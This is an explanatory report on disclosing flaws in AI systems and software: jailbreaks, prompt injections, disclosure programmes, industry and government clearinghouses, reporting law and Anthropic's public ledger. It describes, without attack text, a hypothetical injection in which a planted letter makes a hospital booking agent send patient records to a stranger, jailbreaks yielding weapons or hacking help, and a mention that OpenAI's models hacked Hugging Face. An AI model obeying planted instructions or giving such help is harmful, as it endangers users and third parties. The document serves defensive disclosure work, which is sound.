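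The two most important kinds of flaw here are jailbreaks and instruction injections, usually called prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model gives help its developer meant it to refuse, which mostly endangers people other than the user. Injections affect AI agents, which are models that can take actions, such as sending email. An outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's, which endangers the person or company that relies on it.

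### Why the usual process fits badly

A chatbot that explains how to make a chemical weapon may fall outside OpenSSF's definition of a vulnerability, because its answer need not compromise any data or system. Google's reward programme for security reports accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends complaints about content elsewhere, according to Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *FLARE-AI*. They prefer the word "flaw", which covers anything that lets an AI system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a process for such flaws. The broader term covers more problems, but companies' policies differ, so the same answer could be a flaw in one product and acceptable in another.

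Models also fail only some of the time. Suppose a planted instruction fools an agent in 30 of 100 trials, and a new filter cuts that to 2. An attacker who plants it in 50 documents still has a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The company could fairly point to a great improvement and the researcher to a remaining flaw, so they need to agree on an acceptable success rate for attacks, and on how to measure it, before they can agree that a fix is ready.

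Retraining a model can take months and may change its behaviour in other ways. Adding a filter is quicker, as is requiring the agent to ask a person before doing anything risky. If the company runs the model on its own servers, the filter protects every customer at once, whereas libparcel's users each have to install an update. But customers often can't see which version of a model they are using, and a researcher whose demonstration stops working can't tell whether the company has fixed the weakness or only blocked one wording of the attack.

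Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) disagrees, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The dispute may be partly about what counts as a fix. Blocking a known class could take days, but nobody knows how to make a model that resists every new class.

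A flaw in one company's model may also affect its rivals' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) warned of two jailbreaks that affected several companies' services. CyberMaterial's *AI Vulnerabilities Found in Major Platforms* (2025) names OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as affected companies.

There is also no agreed way to rate these flaws. In the summer of 2026, the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because a jailbreak got it to help with hacking. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of such jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is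 to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

Unlike a CVSS base score, this score changes over time. A jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. It would score 0 now, because every scanner can. Publishing a jailbreak can raise its score by making it easier to find. Assessors may also raise the score if no fix is likely soon, which is sensible because an attacker would have longer to use the jailbreak. But the scale doesn't cover a prompt injection that makes an agent give away its user's data.

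### One weakness in three companies' agents

Suppose a researcher finds that instructions planted in a letter can make a hospital's booking agent send patient records to a stranger. A software company sells the agent, which runs on a model rented from a large laboratory. The laboratory's own agent has the same weakness, and so does an agent from a third company, which publishes its model for anyone to download.

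| | Within days | Within months | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Add a filter to its service | Train a more resistant model | Control what its customers let their agents do |
| Software company | Make the agent ask a person before it sends records | Redesign the agent so that the part that reads letters can't send anything | Retrain the rented model |
| Open-weight developer | Publish a filter and safer settings | Release a retrained model | Change the copies people have downloaded |
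| Hospital | Stop the agent sending email | Move to a safer product | Repair the agent |

All three companies need the full report on the same day. But the researcher may have tested only the hospital's agent and may not know whose model it uses. The software company will probably tell the laboratory, because it needs the laboratory's help. Neither has much reason to tell the open-weight developer. The hospital also needs to be told, but it can act on a short warning that leaves out the planted text.

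With libparcel, the natural time to publish is when the patch is finished. These companies may never have a complete fix, so they should agree to publish once each has put its quick protections in place, or on a fixed date if one of them is slow. In the advisory, they should name the products, explain what an attacker could make the products do, and tell users which settings to change. They can leave out the text that triggers the flaw.

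Publishing sooner makes sense if attacks have begun, because the hospital can protect itself without waiting for a fix. The exact text of the attack is useful mainly to attackers and to people who test the fixes, so the companies could give it privately to independent testers, who could check that a filter blocks more than the original wording.

### Getting a report to everyone affected

CERT/CC is the obvious organisation to coordinate a case like this. Its parent institute at Carnegie Mellon saw the need for an AI security response team in summer 2023, and the team was working within about six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who find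 a flaw in one system are not "looking across all the vendors" for the same weakness. CERT/CC can look across vendors, bring the companies into one VINCE case and issue CVE identifiers.

A joint programme can't supply a fix that doesn't exist. In a CERT/CC note by Christopher Cullen on another jailbreak, the vendor thanks the reporter and says it is "constantly working to make our models safer", which gives customers nothing to install.

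*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors, proposed a fuller system with standard flaw reports, company disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. Researchers need the legal protection because testing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's terms of use.

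Some of the same people released FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, in July 2026. They had surveyed 12 existing systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only two systems asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, which anyone planning an embargo needs to know. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen companies could take a day or more of filling in forms.

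FLARE-AI has about 30 questions, six of which are required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool directs reporters with such material to the proper authorities, since even holding it as evidence may be illegal. For other flaws, it generates a machine-readable report, suggests recipients and lets the reporter choose among them. It stores no reports centrally, so a break-in would not expose a collection of unfixed flaws.

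At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through FLARE-AI. With wider membership, it could deliver the report in the hospital example to all three companies on the same day, but they would still need to agree on a publication date. FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, where CERT/CC can arrange that date. Legal protection has to come from the companies or from lawmakers.

### What the laboratories share with one another

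The largest American developers already have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry supports. Every member signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The forum's director, Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, listed six members that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers:

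- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from;
- threats, such as details of people trying to break into models or manipulate them;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. All are limited to safety and security, so a member should not use a rival's report in its marketing.

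Little is public about what members have done with the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. By May, the forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document says how many flaws members shared or how quickly anyone fixed them. The full agreement isn't public, as the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders don't know whether or how the forum enforces it.

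In April 2026, it came to light that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect rivals that copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. Copies may lack the original's safeguards, so this sharing is partly a safety matter. It also protects the three companies' sales, so it is weaker evidence of whether they would share an embarrassing flaw.

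The agreement might not help the hospital. The laboratory could be a member, but the software company and the open-weight developer probably would not be. The forum also focuses on large-scale dangers, and a leak of one hospital's records may not qualify. It plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, but this would still leave out most companies that build products on rented models.

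The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed a broader scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had joined the alliance by August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares the scheme to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Contributors to the draft include Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had hacked the month before.

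SAFE's proposed deadlines are unusually specific. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a member would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to legal and security limits. These rules would help the hospital if the booking agent had already sent records to a stranger. They would help less with a flaw that a researcher found before anyone exploited it, because SAFE deals with incidents and near misses. SAFE was still a draft in August, and it is unclear whether any company has reported an incident under it.

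### Sharing with rivals without hiding failures

Sharing a flaw with rivals makes a leak more likely, and a leaked jailbreak can be dangerous immediately because anyone can copy the text. But the added risk is small if few companies know. At the leak and rediscovery rates in the libparcel embargo example, telling three companies instead of one raises the chance of a leak over 30 days from 0.6% to 1.8%. The chance that an outsider finds the flaw in that time is 14%, and if only one company had been told, the other two would have no defence ready.

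Sharing is no longer justified if the details go to everybody who uses an agent. At the same leak rate, sending the planted text to 500 hospitals would give a 95% chance of a leak within 30 days. Developers should therefore share examples of an attack only with the teams that build defences, and send customers instructions. In some cases they could share a finished filter instead of the examples.

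Confidentiality can also protect a company's reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Under Anthropic's terms, researchers need its consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers may not be free to warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. The companies grade the reports themselves, using unpublished criteria. They have reasons to grade low, since a serious jailbreak is bad publicity and a written record of it could help someone sue them.

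These incentives don't show that either company has hidden a failure, since a company can also stay silent through neglect. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but got only an automated reply. That looks more like neglect than concealment, but an outsider can't easily tell which it was.

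Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open, although it pays nothing. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. If a jailbreak involves weapons, that may justify keeping the prompts and answers secret for much longer, perhaps indefinitely, but it is a weak reason to hide that the jailbreak existed or how long the company took to block it.

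Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks by one standard, tell every affected laboratory at the same time, and publish figures on severity and repair times. This would stop companies from assessing their own work. But the clearinghouse would have to keep at least some working jailbreaks to check whether fixes hold, which would give attackers a reason to target it that they don't have with FLARE-AI. It should store these jailbreaks separately from the reports and let very few people open them.

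The Frontier Model Forum could publish figures much sooner, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked it to. It would not have to name a company or describe an attack. For each flaw a member shared, it could report how many other members had the same weakness and how long they took to add a protection. If most flaws affected only one company, there would be less reason to send attack examples to all six.

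## Governments as recipients, and the law on sharing

A bank that finds the libparcel flaw may want to tell the government as well as the library's two volunteers. A government can warn every hospital in the country, but its intelligence agencies might prefer to leave the flaw unfixed. American companies can mostly choose whether to report, while the EU and China require some reports by law.

### Gold Eagle

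Gold Eagle is the US government's clearinghouse for vulnerability reports. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it in consultation with the National Cyber Director, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and helps defend American ones. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

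The White House (2026) announced the launch of Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA and the Department of War.

According to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), Gold Eagle's own platform collects AI-generated reports in bulk and sends selected ones to VINCE, where CERT/CC can bring the affected vendors together. If the bank submitted 40 findings, Gold Eagle would check them, merge the duplicates and pass on those that needed coordination. Other accounts describe the relationship between the two systems differently. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places the clearinghouse inside VINCE. CISA advises people who report flaws in the traditional way to keep using VINCE.

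Even that advice soon needed updating. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA would launch VINCE-NT, a replacement for VINCE, on 17 September and require it for all reports to the agency after 17 November. The older VINCE stays open for reports to CERT/CC. It is unclear which of the two systems Gold Eagle now sends reports to.

The executive order also requires the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to coordinate scanning. A senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said this would prevent participants from wasting resources by scanning for the same flaws. The government has not explained how participants would tell Gold Eagle what they have scanned, or who would see that information. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*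 reports that Gold Eagle will also look for flaws itself, using closed models including Anthropic's Mythos.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that this coordination "only works on the people inside the tent", because independent researchers will scan whatever they like. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from repeating one another's scans.

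When Gold Eagle launched, administrators were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaking them. Two weeks later, Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) listed questions the government had left open, including who takes part, how long findings stay inside the programme, and whether a software company may warn its own customers. In August, Moussouris said CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size. It is unclear how many reports Gold Eagle has handled since then, or how many flaws it has helped to fix.

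Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard leads Athena, thought Gold Eagle could be useful "when you know something needs national coordination". That seems the right role for it. The volunteers and a few distributors can handle most flaws in libparcel, but a flaw that endangers scanners in hundreds of hospitals requires somebody who can reach those hospitals and knows whether foreign hackers are interested in them.

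The Treasury is an odd choice to run the clearinghouse, though it may have been chosen because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and maintainers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA. The Treasury lacks both that trust and those relationships. A finance ministry may also notice a danger to banks more easily than one to hospitals.

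### What the 2015 Act protects

A bank's lawyers will ask what happens if a regulator treats a vulnerability report as proof of poor security. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports one lawyer's warning that reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called CISA 2015 to distinguish it from the agency. If a company meets the Act's conditions, it is protected from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over what it shared. The information is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) also lists protection from regulatory enforcement. Before sharing, companies must remove personal data not directly related to the threat,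 as PYMNTS's *Banks Brace for Cyber Fight as CISA Faces Expiration* explains.

The Act covers two kinds of information. One is a "cyber threat indicator", which includes information that describes or identifies a security vulnerability, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026). Nobody need have attacked the flaw yet. The other is a "defensive measure", such as a filter that blocks an attack. For libparcel, the protections might work out like this:

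| What the bank does | Do the Act's sharing protections apply? |
|---|---|
| Describes the flaw to another bank | Probably |
| Sends the other bank a filter or a patch | Probably |
| Submits the flaw to Gold Eagle | Unclear |
| Scans libparcel | No, because a scan isn't sharing |
| Agrees with other banks to boycott a slow vendor | No |

The third row is uncertain because Carnegie Mellon, a university, operates VINCE. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through VINCE counts as sharing with the federal government, or that it gets full protection without passing through the government's designated channel. The Treasury could remove much of this doubt by publishing terms for Gold Eagle that state which route qualifies.

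It is also unclear whether the Act covers every kind of flaw in AI models. An instruction injection that makes a booking agent leak patient records looks like an ordinary security vulnerability, but a jailbreak that produces advice on weapons fits the Act and OpenSSF's definition of a vulnerability less clearly. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to add some definitions, for example for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training on its answers.

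Researchers who find flaws have less legal protection. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting, and any administration can change it.

### An Act that keeps almost expiring

A stopgap funding bill moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Congress had already let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025, then revived it through a series of short extensions with brief gaps between them.

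A ten-year renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over online speech. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to put the renewal into the annual defence bill. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, describes a similar appeal that cited AI.

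It is hard to tell how much damage a lapse does. When the Act first lapsed, American Banker's *Key cybersecurity law expires, leaving banks exposed* predicted that legal reviews would slow or stop the flow of information. A year later, Daniel had not seen "too much change", although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The joint programmes began during that year, so the uncertainty did not deter everyone. But those programmes have large members with plenty of lawyers, and a regional hospital group might be more cautious.

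A White House official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. Information that companies share before the Act expires stays protected, so a lapse would mainly affect new reports. But a programme can't stop work on a critical flaw while Congress debates renewal, so it should have contracts ready that cover confidentiality and liability among its members. Those contracts can't exempt members from antitrust law or bind a regulator.

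### What rivals may tell one another

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, dividing up customers or jointly shutting out another company. Regular private meetings between rivals make such agreements easier, even if the meetings began for a good reason. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing security information can itself weaken price competition between two firms.

A technical description of the libparcel flaw is safe to exchange because it does not reveal a company's prices or plans to rivals. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission took this view of such exchanges in a joint statement in 2014, a year before Congress passed the Act. The Act explicitly exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another deal with a threat. It does not permit price-fixing, boycotts,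 or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

Two banks can therefore discuss how to block a malformed file, but they shouldn't discuss what each will pay a vendor for the repair. Chainguard and RapidFort, which both sell hardened software, can work on the same patch in Akrites, but they aren't allowed to agree on what to charge for it.

Embargoes are less straightforward, because rivals that accept one are agreeing on when to release a product update. The agreement is easiest to defend if the maintainers choose the date for security reasons and the embargo lasts no longer than the repair requires. Admission rules need similar care, because large cloud companies that kept a smaller competitor out of a programme without a security reason could face a claim that they had acted together to exclude it. Publishing the criteria and giving a written reason for each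 refusal would reduce that risk.

### When the law requires a report

An embargo can also conflict with a legal duty to tell a government. Since 11 September 2026 (the date TechInformed gives), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty applies when there is reliable evidence that someone has maliciously exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission, so it does not cover a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited.

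Suppose a company sells a backup program containing libparcel in Europe and has accepted an embargo until 30 October. At 9 a.m. on 10 October, it learns that an attacker has used the flaw to break into a customer's server. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on 11 October, a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on 13 October, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The company must also tell affected customers about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

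Libparcel's volunteers don't have this duty, because they don't supply the library commercially. The hospital-scanner maker doesn't either, because medical devices have their own EU rules. The hospital could therefore be in as much danger as the backup company's customers but get no warning under this law.

No private agreement can override the legal duty to report. A programme can promise not to tell the authorities about a flaw only until a manufacturer has evidence of an attack, so its embargo terms should contain an exception for reports that the law requires. This exception weakens the embargo less than it may seem, because CERT/CC already advises ending an embargo early once attackers are using a flaw.

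Reporting a flaw to the authorities increases the number of people who know about it, though it does not make the flaw public. The response team that first receives the report normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold, but can delay this for security reasons. If 27 national teams each leaked once in 5,000 days on average, telling them all 14 days before publication would add about a 7% chance of a leak. That risk is reasonable when at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, but would be harder to justify for every flaw that a researcher finds.

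The duty could also make companies reluctant to exchange evidence of attacks. If Akrites tells 19 members that somebody has exploited libparcel, those that sell affected products in the EU may each have 24 hours to report, so some might prefer not to be told. Akrites could reduce this reluctance by sending the evidence to every affected manufacturer at the same time, with a draft notification.

China's rule is much broader. Since 1 September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report vulnerabilities in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them, even if no one has used them in an attack. The rule also forbids anyone to disclose an unpublished vulnerability to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's supplier. A Chinese researcher could probably tell libparcel's volunteers about the flaw,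 but apparently could not tell Akrites.

| | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | No general duty for software makers | Manufacturers | Suppliers of network products |
| What triggers the duty | Not applicable | Evidence of an attack | Learning of the flaw |
| First deadline | Not applicable | 24 hours | 2 days |

In December 2021 the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for failing to promptly report Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging tool, to the ministry. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had told the Apache Software Foundation about the flaw the month before. Apache needed the report to write a fix, so the engineer had acted correctly by the ordinary standards of coordinated disclosure.

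If the volunteers give the patch early to a distributor that has to follow China's rule, they should assume that the ministry will know about the flaw two days later. This is a reason to notify such distributors close to the release date, but not to exclude every Chinese distributor, whose users also need protection.

### Defence and intelligence

Western governments face a similar suspicion, because many of them also break into computers. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw that isn't publicly known or keep it for intelligence, law enforcement or military use. Representatives of several agencies weigh the value of using the flaw against the danger of leaving users exposed. The NSA, which has an interest in the outcome, provides the secretariat.

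CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* states that the VEP's members do not rule on vulnerability reports the agency collects under its disclosure policy, so they cannot vote to keep the bank's libparcel report secret for intelligence agencies to use. CISA may also publish a flaw as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, if the vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable.

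The exemption prevents a formal decision to withhold a flaw, but doesn't by itself stop an intelligence officer who sees the report from using the flaw before the patch comes out. CISA also wrote the policy before Gold Eagle existed, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers reports that arrive through the Treasury, or flaws that Gold Eagle finds with its own scans.

The 2015 Act helps with the first gap because it limits the government to a short list of uses for the information it receives. The list includes protecting systems and dealing with certain serious crimes, but not breaking into foreign networks. These limits depend on whether a submission qualifies under the Act, which K&L Gates considers unsettled. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs VINCE, and K&L Gates notes that such institutes owe their sponsor full disclosure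 of their affairs. This doesn't show that the NSA reads the reports, but Gold Eagle should state in writing that the NSA may not use them for attacks.

The case for telling the government anyway is strong when lives are at risk. In July 2026, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK advised that long embargoes "do not necessarily reduce risk". Government agencies can warn hospitals that have never heard of libparcel, and they may know that a criminal group is already targeting scanners, which a private programme seldom knows.

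But a government can lose a secret as well as misuse one. The NSA kept a Windows flaw for its own use for years. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's code for exploiting it, and the following month the WannaCry attack, which used that code, disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many machines didn't have it.

A break-in at Gold Eagle's central store, like one at Akrites's, could expose far more vulnerability reports at once than a break-in at a single project or company. Moussouris asked why attackers would break into more than a thousand projects and companies when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Luta Security advises any organisation that builds such a store to control access strictly and plan for a break-in.

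Suppose 1,000 maintainers each hold one unfixed flaw, and each has a 2% chance of a break-in during a year. On average, 20 flaws would leak that year. If a clearinghouse with the same 2% risk held copies of all of them, the average would rise to about 40, and all 1,000 would have a 1-in-50 chance of leaking at once. The clearinghouse may have better security than a volunteer's inbox, but it will also attract more capable attackers. If it held only the 50 flaws that most needed national coordination, it would add an average of one leak a year.

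Gold Eagle should therefore keep full details only for flaws that need the government's help, and delete any working attack as soon as engineers have tested the fix. For libparcel, CISA could begin with the affected products and the planned release date, which is enough to start locating the scanners. The volunteers can send more if CISA needs it to protect patients, and should do so at once if attacks begin.

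## Accountability to the public

Most people affected by a secret report can't see it until the secrecy ends. Before then, they can still check how many reports a programme has sent, how old those reports are and whether the programme meets its own deadlines, but only if it publishes enough information.

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities and listed three of them. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, could find no CVE for any of the three and wondered about the rest. Since May, Anthropic has run a public dashboard that provides some of the missing information.

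### What the dashboard shows

The dashboard has running totals, lists of published CVE records and GitHub advisories, and a ledger of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Each entry gains detail as the case moves along:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic hasn't yet told the maintainers | A hash and a date |
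| The maintainers have the report | Also the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings |
| The disclosure window has closed | Also the project, the type of bug and, in many cases, Anthropic's analysis |

While libparcel's volunteers worked on a fix, an attacker could learn from the ledger that somebody had a report of a high-severity flaw, but not that the flaw was in libparcel.

The totals leave out most of Project Glasswing because they cover only open-source flaws that Anthropic's own scans found. By May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explains that describing those flaws in full would put users at risk. That justifies withholding the details, but it is a weak reason to withhold each partner's totals. The same update reports that Cloudflare found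 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical. Other partners could publish their totals too, because Anthropic has let them share findings with the public since May, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

### How a hash can prove what Anthropic knew

The hashes commit Anthropic to the contents of a report without revealing them. A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a text, and nobody has a practical way to recover the text from it or to find a second text with the same hash. Anthropic uses a function called SHA-3-512, which produces 128 characters. Adding a full stop to a sentence changes the result completely:

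| Text | Hash begins |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | 01dedd5de4ef |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | 18f4f4bd4196 |

For the libparcel flaw, Anthropic would write a record with the project's name, the location of the faulty code, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings. It would publish the record's hash first, and the record itself once the disclosure window had closed. Anthropic explains how anyone can then hash the record and compare the result with the hash in the ledger. If Anthropic had changed a severity rating from "medium" to "high" after publishing the hash, the two hashes would not match.

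A match proves that the record existed by the day its hash became public, but it doesn't prove the date printed beside the hash. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. In May, Anthropic wrote that the ledger could prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". By November it promised only that people could check the published details against the hashes, which is more accurate.

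The date of a ledger entry matters when two people claim to have found a flaw first, or when somebody asks how long a programme held on to one. Outsiders who keep their own copies of the ledger can show that an entry existed by the date they copied it. Individual researchers have long posted a hash in public when they find a flaw, as a commenter recalls in a forum thread about Project Zero's *Policy and Disclosure*. Anthropic already computes a hash of the dashboard's data for each update. It could post that hash to the oss-security list the same day, so that the date would no longer depend on Anthropic's own records.

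The public can't tell from the hashes what a programme left out. At most 7,349 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate findings have a ledger entry, and a dishonest programme could hide an embarrassing finding by never hashing it. The maintainers would also have to confirm that a flaw is real and that they received the report, because a hash can't show either.

### Why so few reports have led to patches

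By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97. "Disclosed" here means reported to the maintainers, not to the public.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Reports the maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Vulnerabilities known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

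In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still well within the 90-day deadline. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for those patches with Claude and probably misses some. Maintainers also had so much work that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The first reason can have a large effect. Suppose a programme sends 100 reports at the start of one month, then 200, 400 and 800 at the start of the next three, and maintainers fix every flaw in exactly 75 days. At the end of the fourth month they will have fixed 300 of the 1,500 flaws, or 20%, even though nobody has missed a deadline.

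Maintainers also seem to leave minor flaws until later. By May they had patched 14% of the flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical (75 of 530), but only 2% of the other reports (22 of 1,066). Some of those other reports may never lead to a patch because they describe harmless bugs or are wrong.

But recent and minor reports don't account for all the missing patches. By 2 November, all 1,596 reports in the May total were at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws from that group, 967 would still have no known patch. The real minimum is somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from its totals.

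The fall in acknowledgements, from 91% to 71%, may be another sign of overload. It may also reflect a change in what Anthropic sends. In May the company said that maintainers had requested the unreviewed reports it sent, but by November it was apparently sending some without a request.

A better measure would group reports by the month Anthropic sent them, then give the share that maintainers had fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days. Separate figures for severe flaws would show whether maintainers were falling behind or just fixing the most serious ones first. Anthropic could calculate most of this from records it already keeps.

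### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026) reported that the ledger had not changed in the nearly three weeks since its launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. He found only 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being made public, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. The day before, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had criticised Anthropic for withholding details and just saying "trust us".

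Garrity called the next 30 days "the real test", but Anthropic did not update the ledger in that time. The first update came around the end of August, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic added the new findings in bulk, so the reveal dates in the ledger were not the dates the public could first see them. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, which is one drawback of leaving findings in a queue.

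Anthropic has since dealt with some of Garrity's complaints:

| Complaint | Position on 2 November |
|---|---|
| The ledger had stalled | Anthropic had updated the dashboard in August, October and November |
| A FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised was missing | The dashboard lists it |
| The CVE for a flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, was missing | The dashboard lists it |
| Severity ratings came without the CVSS measures behind them | The ledger still gives a one-word rating |
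| Overdue findings remained unpublished | Anthropic gives no count of them |

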